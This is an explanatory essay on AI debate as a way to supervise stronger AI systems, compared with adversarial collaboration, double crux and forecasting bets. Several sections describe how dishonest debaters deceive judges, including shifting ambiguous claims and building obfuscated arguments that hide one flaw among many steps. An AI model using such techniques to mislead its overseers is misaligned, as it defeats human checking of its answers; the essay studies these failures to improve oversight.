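# Adversarial collaboration, crux-finding and forecasting disputes as evidence about AI debate

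## What AI debate is and which human practices resemble it

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people who check their work. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge decides which one wins. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model, and is assumed to be unable to answer the question reliably alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. Scientists, disputants and forecasters were using structured disagreement to try to find the truth long before then, so their record provides evidence, along with experiments on debate, about whether AI debate could work.

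Debate was proposed to help people check answers they could not have produced themselves. Developers train AI systems partly on human verdicts, which works as long as the verdicts are sound. Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how hard they are for people to supervise. In the easiest tasks, a person can demonstrate the behavior for the system to copy. In harder ones, a person cannot do the task but can recognize success, as with a robot doing a backflip. In still harder ones, the answers have flaws too subtle for the person to spot. A second system could point out a flaw, but the person would then have to judge whether it is real, and the criticism may have flaws of its own. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training on their approval will produce models that merely sound truthful.

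### The debate game

Debate turns this regress of criticism into a game. Two systems receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. The judge might be told to favor whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The debates take place during training, when the systems play against copies of themselves and the verdicts serve as the reward. After training, a user can take the opening answer without running the debate.

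Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans his way. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, which the judge had not considered, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure of Bali after the second statement and of Alaska after the third, so the debate continues until one debater has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii partway through, she loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The judge sees only one chain of claims and objections rather than a full list of considerations, but in theory that chain can stand in for a vastly larger tree of possible arguments.

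AI debate depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Where this holds, a debater who opens with a false answer should expect to be exposed, so honesty becomes the way to win. Otherwise, training rewards whichever falsehood is most persuasive. Irving and colleagues treat the assumption as an empirical question to be settled for each setting, and they name several ways it could fail. A judge may hold on to a false belief whatever the honest debater says. The argument may become too complex for the judge to follow. One debater may be so much stronger that its lies go unanswered.

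"AI safety via debate" first tested debate without people. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognize handwritten digits from six pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, and it sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the pixels. To get the higher figure, the liar had to name a false digit at the start. When any wrong guess by the classifier counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time, so much of the benefit came from holding the liar to one digit. The test also favors debate because the debaters could not reveal false pixels, whereas people can make false claims in real arguments.

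### Three human practices

The first human practice that resembles AI debate is adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who expect different results design, run and publish a study together. The name comes from Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*. Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman disagreed about why people often rate "bank teller and active feminist" as more likely than "bank teller" alone, which it logically cannot be. Barbara Mellers collected the data and served as arbiter, the neutral third party who settles disputes over design and analysis. The three presented their method as new, but four months later an *Erratum* (2001) in the same journal withdrew that claim because Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who disagreed over a question about goal-setting, had done much the same with Edwin Locke in 1988. Parker (2024),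 in *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, divides the procedure into four steps: find the exact point of disagreement, agree on what evidence would resolve it, gather that evidence together, and publish the results jointly, whoever turns out to be right. Parker doubts that it would work as well for disputes about values.

Crux-finding is a way of discussing a disagreement by looking for the claims it depends on. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, published an account of its version, "double crux", in 2016. Duncan Sabien wrote it and shared credit for the experimentation with several colleagues. A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. Suppose two people disagree about school uniforms. One thinks uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their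 clothes, the other thinks this is nonsense, and each would switch sides on uniforms if proved wrong about it. That claim is a double crux, and the two can investigate it instead of arguing about uniforms. In *Double Crux*, the later version for CFAR's handbook, Sabien calls the method tentative and says that it has yet to receive formal study.

In the third practice, the parties turn their dispute into a question about something observable by a certain date, put probabilities or money on the answer, and wait for the result. No one person devised this, since wagers are ancient. In a famous 1980 bet, the economist Julian Simon wagered against the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the prices of five metals would fall over ten years, and won. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political forecasts in the 1980s and scoring them against events. Putting numbers on a belief can be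 useful even before the outcome is known. Sabien retells a story from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* about Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst in the 1950s, whose team had agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report. When Kent asked what they meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

### Shared parts and the main difference

All three practices have the same working parts as AI debate, though different people or things fill them.

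| Practice | Who argues | What narrows the dispute | The check | Who or what judges the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI debate | Two AI systems | Each reply attacks a point in the last one | A claim simple enough to assess directly | A judge who could not answer alone |
| Adversarial collaboration | Researchers with rival predictions | Agreement on a test | A joint experiment | The researchers, who may read the result differently |
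| Crux-finding | Two people who disagree | The search for a double crux | Any evidence that bears on the crux | The same two people |
| Forecasts and bets | People with different probabilities | The wording of a question with a date | The event | Rules agreed in advance |

AI debate differs from these human practices mainly in that debaters play to win and mostly argue from what is already known, while human collaborators usually share the aim of finding out and can gather new evidence. When the first experiment of Mellers and colleagues largely supported Kahneman's prediction, Hertwig proposed a second with some items removed from the questionnaire, and this time Hertwig's prediction held. Kahneman then proposed a third. A losing debater cannot propose another experiment. It also cannot concede and carry on, whereas CFAR's method depends on people saying freely what would change their minds.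 Irving and colleagues admit that their game is unnatural in this respect, but they are interested in what happens after training, when both debaters already have the best arguments available.

The contrast is not absolute. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture that looks back on several such projects, Kahneman recalls that he and Hertwig both badly wanted to win and did not entirely trust each other. In the original debate game, the two systems choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Most experiments instead assign one debater the wrong answer. Bettors want to win as much as debaters do, but persuasion doesn't help them because the metal prices settle the bet.

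A second difference, almost as important here, is that an AI debate is decided by an outsider who knows less than the arguers. None of the three human practices has such a judge. Mellers ruled on procedure and left Hertwig and Kahneman to interpret the results. So we can learn a good deal from these practices about narrowing and testing a dispute, but rather little about whether an uninformed listener can pick the honest side. The nearest human case of that is the courtroom, and OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language post about the proposal, compares the judge to a jury hearing expert witnesses.

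### What would count as success

AI debate is meant to help a judge reach the right answer to questions that nobody can check. To measure the judge's accuracy, however, experimenters need questions whose answers they already know, so they imitate the intended setting by putting the judge at an artificial disadvantage. Under information asymmetry, the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories, from which the debaters could show the judge short quotations. Under capability asymmetry, everyone sees the same material, but the debaters are more capable than the judge.

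Interpreting a judge's accuracy after a debate requires two comparisons. The first is with the unaided baseline, which is how often the judge is right with no debate and no adviser. For a question about an unread story with two possible answers, this is close to 50%, and in 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. On other topics, judges start with opinions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments, choosing the questions so that people would generally start with a false belief on about half of them. Their judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. The final accuracy is only slightly better than guessing, but it is a gain of about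 16 points over the baseline. Comparison with the baseline can also show a fall in accuracy. When the AI model Claude Sonnet 4 judged in the same project, its accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, although the drop was just short of statistical significance.

The other number comes from consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The experimenters assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst case of training on human approval, where a person relies on one expert who may be misleading them. They also doubled the adviser's word limit, so that the judge received as much argument per round as in a debate. If debate still does better, the improvement comes from having an opponent rather than from the amount of information.

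A convincing result for debate has to do more than beat consultancy, because a consultant who is wrong half the time is a poor adviser, and an ordinary AI model may well be right more often. Debate should also leave judges more accurate than they were at the start. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after a consultancy. But the debate group had started at 63.2%, so it gained about seven points, while the consultancy group had slipped from 61.4%. Some of debate's ten-point lead therefore came from consultants making judges less accurate.

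Accounts of structured disagreement often count something other than a correct answer as success, such as agreement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows from double crux to build an alternative to debate in which two AI models look for the source of their disagreement and may change their answers. The models ended in agreement at least 96% of the time, and the weaker model that judged them nearly always accepted their shared answer. The judge was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% in standard debate. But on roughly a third of the questions, the two models agreed on the wrong answer even though one of them had started with the right one. Sabien counts double crux as a success when both people accept the same if-then statements, for example that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and otherwise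 should not. Two people can accept those statements and still both be wrong about whether uniforms prevent bullying.

Adversarial collaborations can also be judged by whether they change beliefs, though Kahneman thinks people almost never change their minds on anything that matters. By the end of their joint project, he and Hertwig had each acknowledged limits to their own claims, but Mellers and colleagues wrote that the two still disagreed. They did not consider the project a failure, because it had produced results that neither side expected. A change of mind is also only an improvement if it moves toward the right answer, since a clever liar can talk a judge out of a correct one.

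A collaboration can also be judged by how satisfied its participants are. Kahneman reports that his adversaries generally ended on friendlier terms with him than they began. The collaboration he found most satisfying, with the psychologist Gary Klein, took six or seven years. The two agreed on the conditions under which an expert's intuition deserves trust and became warm friends, but they kept their basic attitudes to experts. Neither their friendship nor their agreement shows whether those conditions are correct. Satisfaction is an even weaker sign of success in AI debate, because a judge is just as content when a debater wins with a falsehood as when one wins with the truth.

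## How a debate narrows a dispute to one checkable step

The possible arguments in a debate such as Alice and Bob's form a tree with the main claim at the top. The subclaims below each claim support it, and the statements at the bottom are simple enough for the judge to check.

Suppose Alice claims that charging drivers to enter a city center would make the air there cleaner. She supports this with ten subclaims, including that fewer people would drive in and that cars cause much of the pollution. Bob disputes that fewer people would drive in. Alice supports that subclaim with ten more, including that traffic fell in another city after it introduced a charge, and Bob disputes that one too. Four levels down, they may be arguing about whether a traffic counter on one road recorded fewer cars in May than a year earlier. The judge looks up the figure, and whoever is right about it wins the debate.

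If every claim has ten subclaims, a tree with four levels has 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 end points. In this debate, Alice has stated only 40 subclaims, and the judge has checked one end point.

### Why one check can be enough

The judge's single check is informative because Bob chose the path to it while trying to win. If the judge instead picked one of the 10,000 end points at random, and only one was false, the chance of finding it would be 0.01%. When Alice and Bob both play perfectly, the end point is true exactly when the main claim is. Suppose that Alice's main claim is false, and that her ten subclaims would prove it if they were all true. Then at least one of them must be false. Bob picks a false one, and the same reasoning applies to whatever Alice offers in support of it, so he can keep picking false claims until he reaches one that the judge can recognize as false. If her main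 claim is true, she can give true subclaims at every level, so the debate ends at a true statement whichever ones Bob picks.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) applies this reasoning to the vacation debate. If a skilled debater arguing against Bali chooses the passport as the best objection and loses, that is evidence that the other objections would have lost too. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the debater can predict which arguments will win.

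A dispute over a count of prime numbers can be narrowed to one step that the judge can check exactly. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues imagine a dishonest debater who claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debater has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and claims five up to 10. The honest debater objects that there are four. The dishonest debater splits that half again and claims two primes between 5 and 10. The only one is 7, which the judge can see without counting the rest. Irving and colleagues describe the same game for ranges far too large to count. The judge only adds and subtracts, then tests a single number at the end.

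### The analogy with complexity theory

Irving and colleagues made the idea precise by treating the judge as an algorithm. Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists treat this as a rough standard for what is practical. If an adviser supplies an answer to check, a polynomial-time judge can also handle the problems in a class called NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to verify. For example, finding the factors of a huge number might take centuries, but a computer can quickly check two proposed factors by multiplying them. If the judge instead watches two perfect debaters, it can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a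 polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

Debaters can help a judge rule on a calculation too long to read by repeatedly halving the part in dispute. Suppose Alice claims that a simulation ends in a certain state after a million steps. She must also say what state it was in halfway through. If her final state is wrong, one of the halves contains a mistake, and Bob says which. They split that half in the same way, and after about 20 halvings one step remains for the judge to check.

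*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines "debate query complexity" as the smallest number of bits that the judge must inspect to decide correctly. In its procedure, Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob gives the location of one mistake. The judge reads the location, then the result of that step and the two values that went into it. A location takes few digits to write even in a very long calculation, so the judge needs at most about 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for problems in a slight extension of PSPACE, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the size of the input, and they give a figure of around 20 for an input of a million bits. Most of these bits give the location, so a person would only judge whether one step follows from two others, not weigh 20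 pieces of evidence.

Irving and colleagues present their comparisons with complexity classes only as analogies, and they don't expect real training to reach all of PSPACE. The proofs make three assumptions that may not hold outside mathematics: the question breaks down into subclaims that settle it, the judge checks the last step correctly, and the debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes.

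### The assumptions applied to an empirical claim

A count of primes can be split into subclaims that prove it, because the counts for two halves of a range always add up to the total. Alice's subclaims about the city center are only evidence for her main claim. All ten could be true and the air could still get dirtier for a reason nobody listed, such as drivers circling just outside the zone. A dishonest debater can therefore choose true subclaims that together give a false impression, and an opponent who may only attack individual subclaims will find nothing to attack. In *Debate update*, a December 2020 follow-up to the same research, Barnes and Christiano describe a remedy. The opponent can also challenge whether the subclaims in a round really favor the answer they are meant to support, and the debate then turns to that question. This helps, but the judge may then have to weigh the evidence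 as a whole, which the tree was supposed to make unnecessary.

The final check is also harder in an empirical dispute, which ends in sources, measurements and judgments. A judge can confirm that a table shows a 12% fall in traffic, but will find it much harder to confirm that the counters worked or that the other city is similar enough to be a guide. A judge cannot check some facts at all. Irving and Askell give the example of a coin toss that only the debaters have seen. Barnes and colleagues met a milder case in a question about the strange behavior of a slinky. Videos showed what it does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation of why. The team decided to avoid such questions because they did not expect debate to work when a debater's whole case is that somebody observed the result. Much medical and policy knowledge is like this. A trial can show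 that a treatment works before anyone understands why, so a debate about the treatment has to end with the judge trusting a document.

Perfect play requires Bob to know which of Alice's subclaims is false. In the city-center case, he may have good reason to think the charge would fail, perhaps because similar schemes usually have, but not know where her argument goes wrong. This was the most serious problem when researchers tried debate with people.

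### Trials with human debaters

In 2019, AI systems could not argue about hard questions in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that researchers run debates with people as both the debaters and the judge. The main uncertainty was whether human judges are good enough, and social scientists could study that without any machine learning. Irving and Askell suspected that judges above some level of ability would reach answers they could not have found alone, while debaters would learn to exploit the biases of judges below it. Nobody knew which side of this threshold most people were on. Tetlock's research had found that some amateurs forecast world events unusually well and that training helps, so Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges" in the same way.

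They also say that a fair test needs more than questions with known answers. The wrong answer must be plausible, and neither debater should have room to write out a complete proof. The debaters also need practice, because an honest debater might beat a beginner who lies but lose to an expert who does.

Irving and Askell's informal trials showed how easily a test can mislead. In one, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and described it to a judge who could not see it. At the end, each could reveal one pixel. The honest debater usually won by forcing the disagreement into smaller and smaller parts of the picture. But a judge could also win by asking both debaters to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. People struggle to invent details that quickly, but an AI system might not. In another trial, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the layperson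 judging them sided with the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never noticed. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions in the next debate.

A team at OpenAI that included Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving began more systematic trials in 2019. They used short, tricky problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They had started with online crowdworkers, who rushed, but debates remained unreliable even when very capable judges spent about an hour on them. To revise the rules quickly, the team then set aside statistical comparisons. We can therefore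 learn a lot from the trials about how dishonest debaters escape refutation, but very little about how often judges are right.

At first the debaters wrote whatever they liked, and the dishonest ones ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to steer the debate away from a weak point. The judge lost track of which objections still needed an answer. So Barnes and colleagues introduced fixed rounds. Each debater made an argument of two to four claims in no more than 250 characters and then objected to parts of the other's argument. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and the result of the last round decided the whole debate.

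### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Dishonest debaters adapted by making claims with two meanings. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the trapped air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. Whenever the honest debater attacked one part of the argument, the dishonest debater switched to the meaning that made that part true. The honest debater could explain the trick in principle, but often not in 250 characters to someone already confused by displacement.

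The remedy was cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the disputed statement. The copy does not know which part of the argument the debater will attack. If it answers that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers that the term includes both the ice and the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

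Developers can copy an AI system but not a person, so Barnes and colleagues needed substitutes for copies of their human debaters. In one, the debaters returned to the earlier point in the debate and replayed it from there whenever an answer came as a surprise. In another, untested when the team described the rules, a teammate who had not seen the later rounds would answer. The team found cross-examination promising in practice. In theory, it extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a complexity class that includes problems whose solutions are too long for a judge to read.

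Another change dealt with probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano replaced wins and losses with a scoring rule, a formula under which debaters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

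### Obfuscated arguments

One problem remained after all these changes. An early sign of it appeared when Barnes argued both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. Barnes believed the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But a dishonest debater could argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, that the pressure was higher in one pipe and would push the water farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

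Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can locate the flaw, and the argument is too long to search. Suppose it has a hundred steps, one of which is wrong. An honest debater who cannot tell which has to challenge one at random and finds the flaw 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, the judge sees a correct step and sides with the dishonest debater. To have a 90% chance of finding the flaw, the judge would have to check 90 steps, so debate would save little work over checking the whole argument.

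Barnes and Christiano describe a simple way to build such arguments. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these assertions is wrong, because either A is false or it does not imply F, but nobody knows which. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way, using a new statement. After seven levels there are 128 end points, and only one is false. In practice the argument also has to sound like something an honest expert would say. Barnes and Christiano thought they could do this for every physics question they had been studying.

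A judge who rejects every long argument that might hide a flaw will also reject some true conclusions, because some need long arguments. When an honest debater gives a correct hundred-step proof, a dishonest opponent can claim that it contains a mistake nobody can locate. The judge can check a step and find it correct, but the same thing would almost always happen with an obfuscated argument that does contain a mistake. Being confident in each step does not help much either. If each of a hundred steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that they all are is only 37%.

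Debaters can write out a short argument in full and let a computer check it. This doesn't always work for longer arguments because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an AI system may reach an answer by a short route of its own even though the version a human could judge is too long to produce. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is small enough to search, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They believed that many important decisions cannot be justified in either way. In the complexity analogy, limiting the debaters' computing power reduces the reach of debate from PSPACE to a class called MA, in which one adviser supplies a written proof and the judge may use random choices to check it. A second debater would then add little in principle.

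### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

The most developed reply, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), changes what the honest opponent has to do by giving the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers the question and divides her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely her answer and each subclaim are to be true. Alice chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim in turn. At the last level, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimate. Alice's reward grows with the size of Bob's errors, provided she gets their direction right. She also gets a reward at the start if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

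Bob can now deal with a flaw that he cannot find. Suppose again that one of a hundred subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob says that Alice's answer is almost certainly wrong and that each subclaim has a 99% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent because he expects exactly one subclaim to be false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate was off by one percentage point and she gains almost nothing. If she hides another flaw among a hundred subclaims at the next level, the error she can point to is even smaller.

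This protection makes an honest Alice's task harder. If she offers a correct proof with a hundred essential steps, Bob can give the same numbers, and she can show only that he was slightly too pessimistic about one step. She needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, in which small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims cannot greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Their example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so a few undetected mistakes would not change the conclusion.

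Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under these rules, an honest Alice can win if she has a stable argument and can answer every question that might arise in it. They also prove that an honest Bob can win on average against false answers, even when Alice's argument is unstable and full of hidden flaws. A true conclusion that has only unstable arguments therefore loses. The rules limit the damage from obfuscation but do not solve Barnes and Christiano's problem of telling a long correct proof from a long flawed one. The researchers corrected the proof of Bob's guarantee in July 2026 after finding an error in their definition of stability. The bound on Bob's computing effort grows about eightfold with every subclaim added at a level, reaching a factor of about a billion with ten subclaims, so the guarantee is useful only for arguments that divide into a few parts at a time.

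*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler rules for the same kind of argument. Alice again divides her claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. Suppose the claim is that most papers in a field support some assumption, and Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If there is no such majority, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as favorable are not, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one of them. If she instead says that 50 papers out of 99 are favorable, a single mistake could reverse the result. Bob would have to check all 50, so he objects and wins.

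The chance of catching a lie shrinks with each level. If every claim in the tree has two-thirds support, a debate through four levels has at least a 1 in 256 chance of catching the lie, and about 590 debates would be enough to catch it 90% of the time. That is a lot of debates, but a four-level tree with 99 papers or subclaims under each claim has about 96 million end points. Li and colleagues also prove that no rules can do substantially better if the debaters can consult human judgment but not examine how it works. Better rules for choosing which claims to check will therefore not solve the problem for arguments that depend on every one of a great many steps.

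This is fairly good news for empirical claims, because evidence from many separate studies is more stable than a long proof. However, Li and colleagues assume that everyone already agrees on how the subclaims settle the main claim. In their example, the majority of sound papers wins. But journals may publish favorable results more readily than unfavorable ones, so every paper Bob samples could be sound while the majority is misleading. He would find no false subclaim to challenge, because the mistake is in the rule. In policy disputes, people who agree on how much cleaner the air would be may also disagree about whether the improvement justifies the cost to drivers, which counting studies can't settle.

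### When the person checking makes mistakes

All these results assume the human answer at the end of the debate is correct. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) drop this assumption in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. They analyze a person who questions a single AI adviser, but someone who checks the last step of a debate can go wrong in the same two ways. The person may carry out the check properly but miss a false claim because they happened to look in the wrong place, or they may carry out the check badly. If *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes a proper check, and *c* is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check properly, then a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

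The person can ask for more checks and accept the claim only if it passes all of them, but each extra check is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. Suppose that a proper check exposes a false claim half the time and that the person carries out 90% of checks properly. A false claim then passes each check up to 55% of the time, so six checks are needed to bring the chance of accepting it below 5%. Even if the adviser always answers well, a true claim is guaranteed only a 53% chance of passing all six. If the person gets 99% of checks right, five checks are enough and the guaranteed chance rises to 95%. A small difference in how reliably the person checks the final step can therefore decide whether the procedure is useful for establishing that a claim is true.

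Dividing an argument into smaller steps should make each step easier to check, but the gain has to outweigh the added chances of error. Zhang and colleagues did not measure this trade-off with people, though they cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

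The calculation also requires a known limit on how often a false claim can pass. Zhang and colleagues use the example of an organizer who wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. The organizer can list every requirement, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once, and check some at random. With a hundred requirements and at least one conflict, each proper check has at least a 1% chance of finding one. Nobody can list every way a city-center charge might fail to clean the air, so a judge could check many sources and still not know how likely a false claim was to survive.

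## Finding the claim on which a disagreement turns

In double crux, two people who disagree tell each other which claims their views depend on. A debater who wants to win has to guess which of the opponent's claims matter most and attack those. Sabien notes that arguing to win also gives people a reason to hide what their view depends on. They may list the real reason among eleven others and let the opponent waste time on the rest. Each person knows the structure of their own beliefs better than an opponent can guess it, so two people who both want the right answer can save a lot of effort by being open.

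### The steps of double crux

CFAR taught the method in five steps. Suppose Maya wants a school to adopt uniforms and Tom is against it.

The two people start by stating their disagreement. It can be a difference in confidence, as when one thinks a claim is 60% likely and the other thinks it is 90% likely.

Next they make the disagreement concrete by agreeing on which school they mean and what counts as a uniform, and each says what they would expect to see if they were right. CFAR advises people to discuss whether Steve should have said hello when he got off the elevator yesterday, rather than whether he should be more sociable. Some disagreements disappear at this point because the two people meant different things, and CFAR counts that as a success.

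Then Maya and Tom list their cruxes separately, so that neither influences the other. Maya writes that uniforms would reduce bullying and save parents money. Tom writes that uniforms would do nothing about bullying and that teenagers should choose their own clothes. When they compare lists, Maya says she would stop supporting uniforms if they didn't reduce bullying, and Tom says he would accept them if they did, so whether uniforms reduce bullying is a double crux. CFAR suggests that people who cannot say why they hold a view describe the better world they expect it to bring about, which often shows which beliefs the view depends on.

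Before going further, they test the crux by imagining each possible answer. Maya pictures a school where uniforms have made no difference to bullying. If she still wants uniforms there because they save parents money, then bullying was not her crux and they have to look for another.

Finally they repeat the process, because they can't look up whether uniforms would reduce bullying at this school. They ask what that depends on, and find that they disagree about whether pupils there get picked on mainly for their clothes. They could find out by surveying the pupils. CFAR advises continuing until they reach a claim that people can research or test.

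People who use the method have to accept that they might be wrong, assume that the other person is sincere, and believe that the question has an answer. CFAR warns that if only one of them knows the method, a hostile partner may see a request to discuss underlying reasons as a trap. For an AI debater rewarded only for winning, the request would be a trap, because revealing a crux shows the opponent which claim to attack.

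People also need to know something about the subject. A commenter on Sabien's account described practitioners discussing a question much like whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. They knew no medicine, and they searched for cruxes among their existing beliefs instead of opening a textbook.

### Double crux in probabilities

Maya and Tom can find the claim their disagreement depends on without being certain of anything. Let A be the claim that uniforms would reduce bullying at the school, and B the claim that pupils there get picked on mainly for their clothes. Both think that A has a probability of 0.8 if B is true and 0.3 if B is false, so they disagree about A only because they disagree about how likely B is.

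| | Probability of B | Probability of A | A if B proves true | A if B proves false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Tom | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If B proves true, Tom's probability for A rises by 45 percentage points and Maya's by five. If B proves false, Maya's falls by 45 points and Tom's by five. Either way they end up agreeing, although neither is sure about A. Their whole disagreement about A comes from their disagreement about B. They are 80 points apart on B, and both consider A 50 points more likely if B is true than if it is false, so they are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40 points, apart on A.

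Suppose Tom thinks bullies who can't mock clothes will find something else to mock. He gives A a probability of 0.4 if B is true and 0.3 if it is false, so he starts at 0.31. If B proves true, Maya moves to 0.8 and Tom only to 0.4. They started 44 points apart and are still 40 apart. B was a crux for Maya but not for Tom, so they should have been discussing what bullies do when everyone dresses alike.

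Finding a double crux also doesn't settle it. With the numbers in the table, a survey result that is three times as likely if B is true as if it is false would raise Maya's probability for B from 90% to 96% and Tom's from 10% to 25%. They would still be about 36 points apart on A, compared with 40 before. A judge who watches an AI debate narrow to a single claim is in a similar position if the evidence on that claim is weak.

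### When no single claim is decisive

Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, objects that disagreements like Maya and Tom's are the exception. Lewis argues that on most subjects where reasonable people differ, a person's view rests on many considerations, and changing their mind about any one of them would not reverse it.

Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether Britain should raise its top rate of income tax, then weighs twelve independent considerations that each raise the odds by a fifth. That person ends up 90% confident that it should. If one of the twelve turns out to be worthless, their confidence drops only to 88%. An opponent who thinks all twelve point the other way, with the same strength, is at 10%. Persuading the opponent that one of them favors the increase raises that to 14%. Neither person has a crux, because they would have to reconsider many of the twelve before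 changing their mind.

A question may also be a crux for only one side of a disagreement. Lewis and Carl Shulman bet money on whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was doing good research. Losing would have changed Lewis's mind, but Shulman could have lost and reasonably kept a favorable view because of other evidence.

Lewis proposes a consistency test for cruxes. If you would give up a belief on learning that its crux was false, you cannot be more confident of the belief than of the crux. Someone who is 90% sure that a tax rise would be bad, and names the risk of a recession as the crux, has to be at least 90% sure that it would cause one. If they are only 60% sure, they must have other reasons for the belief. Lewis offered odds of five to one that more than a quarter of people's cruxes would fail this test. However, the test applies only to strict cruxes. With the probabilities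 in the table, anyone who gave B a probability below 0.6 would be more confident of A than of B, even though B could still account for the whole disagreement.

Instructors who taught double crux replied that many considerations often depend on one assumption. People have plenty of reasons to believe that a falling object accelerates at 9.8 meters per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments, but none of those reasons would matter if they turned out to be on the Moon. Someone may also accept every argument about the harm from global warming and still see little point in cutting emissions, because they think the problem is so bad that only geoengineering, a deliberate intervention in the climate, could help. More evidence of harm won't change this person's mind, though evidence about geoengineering might.

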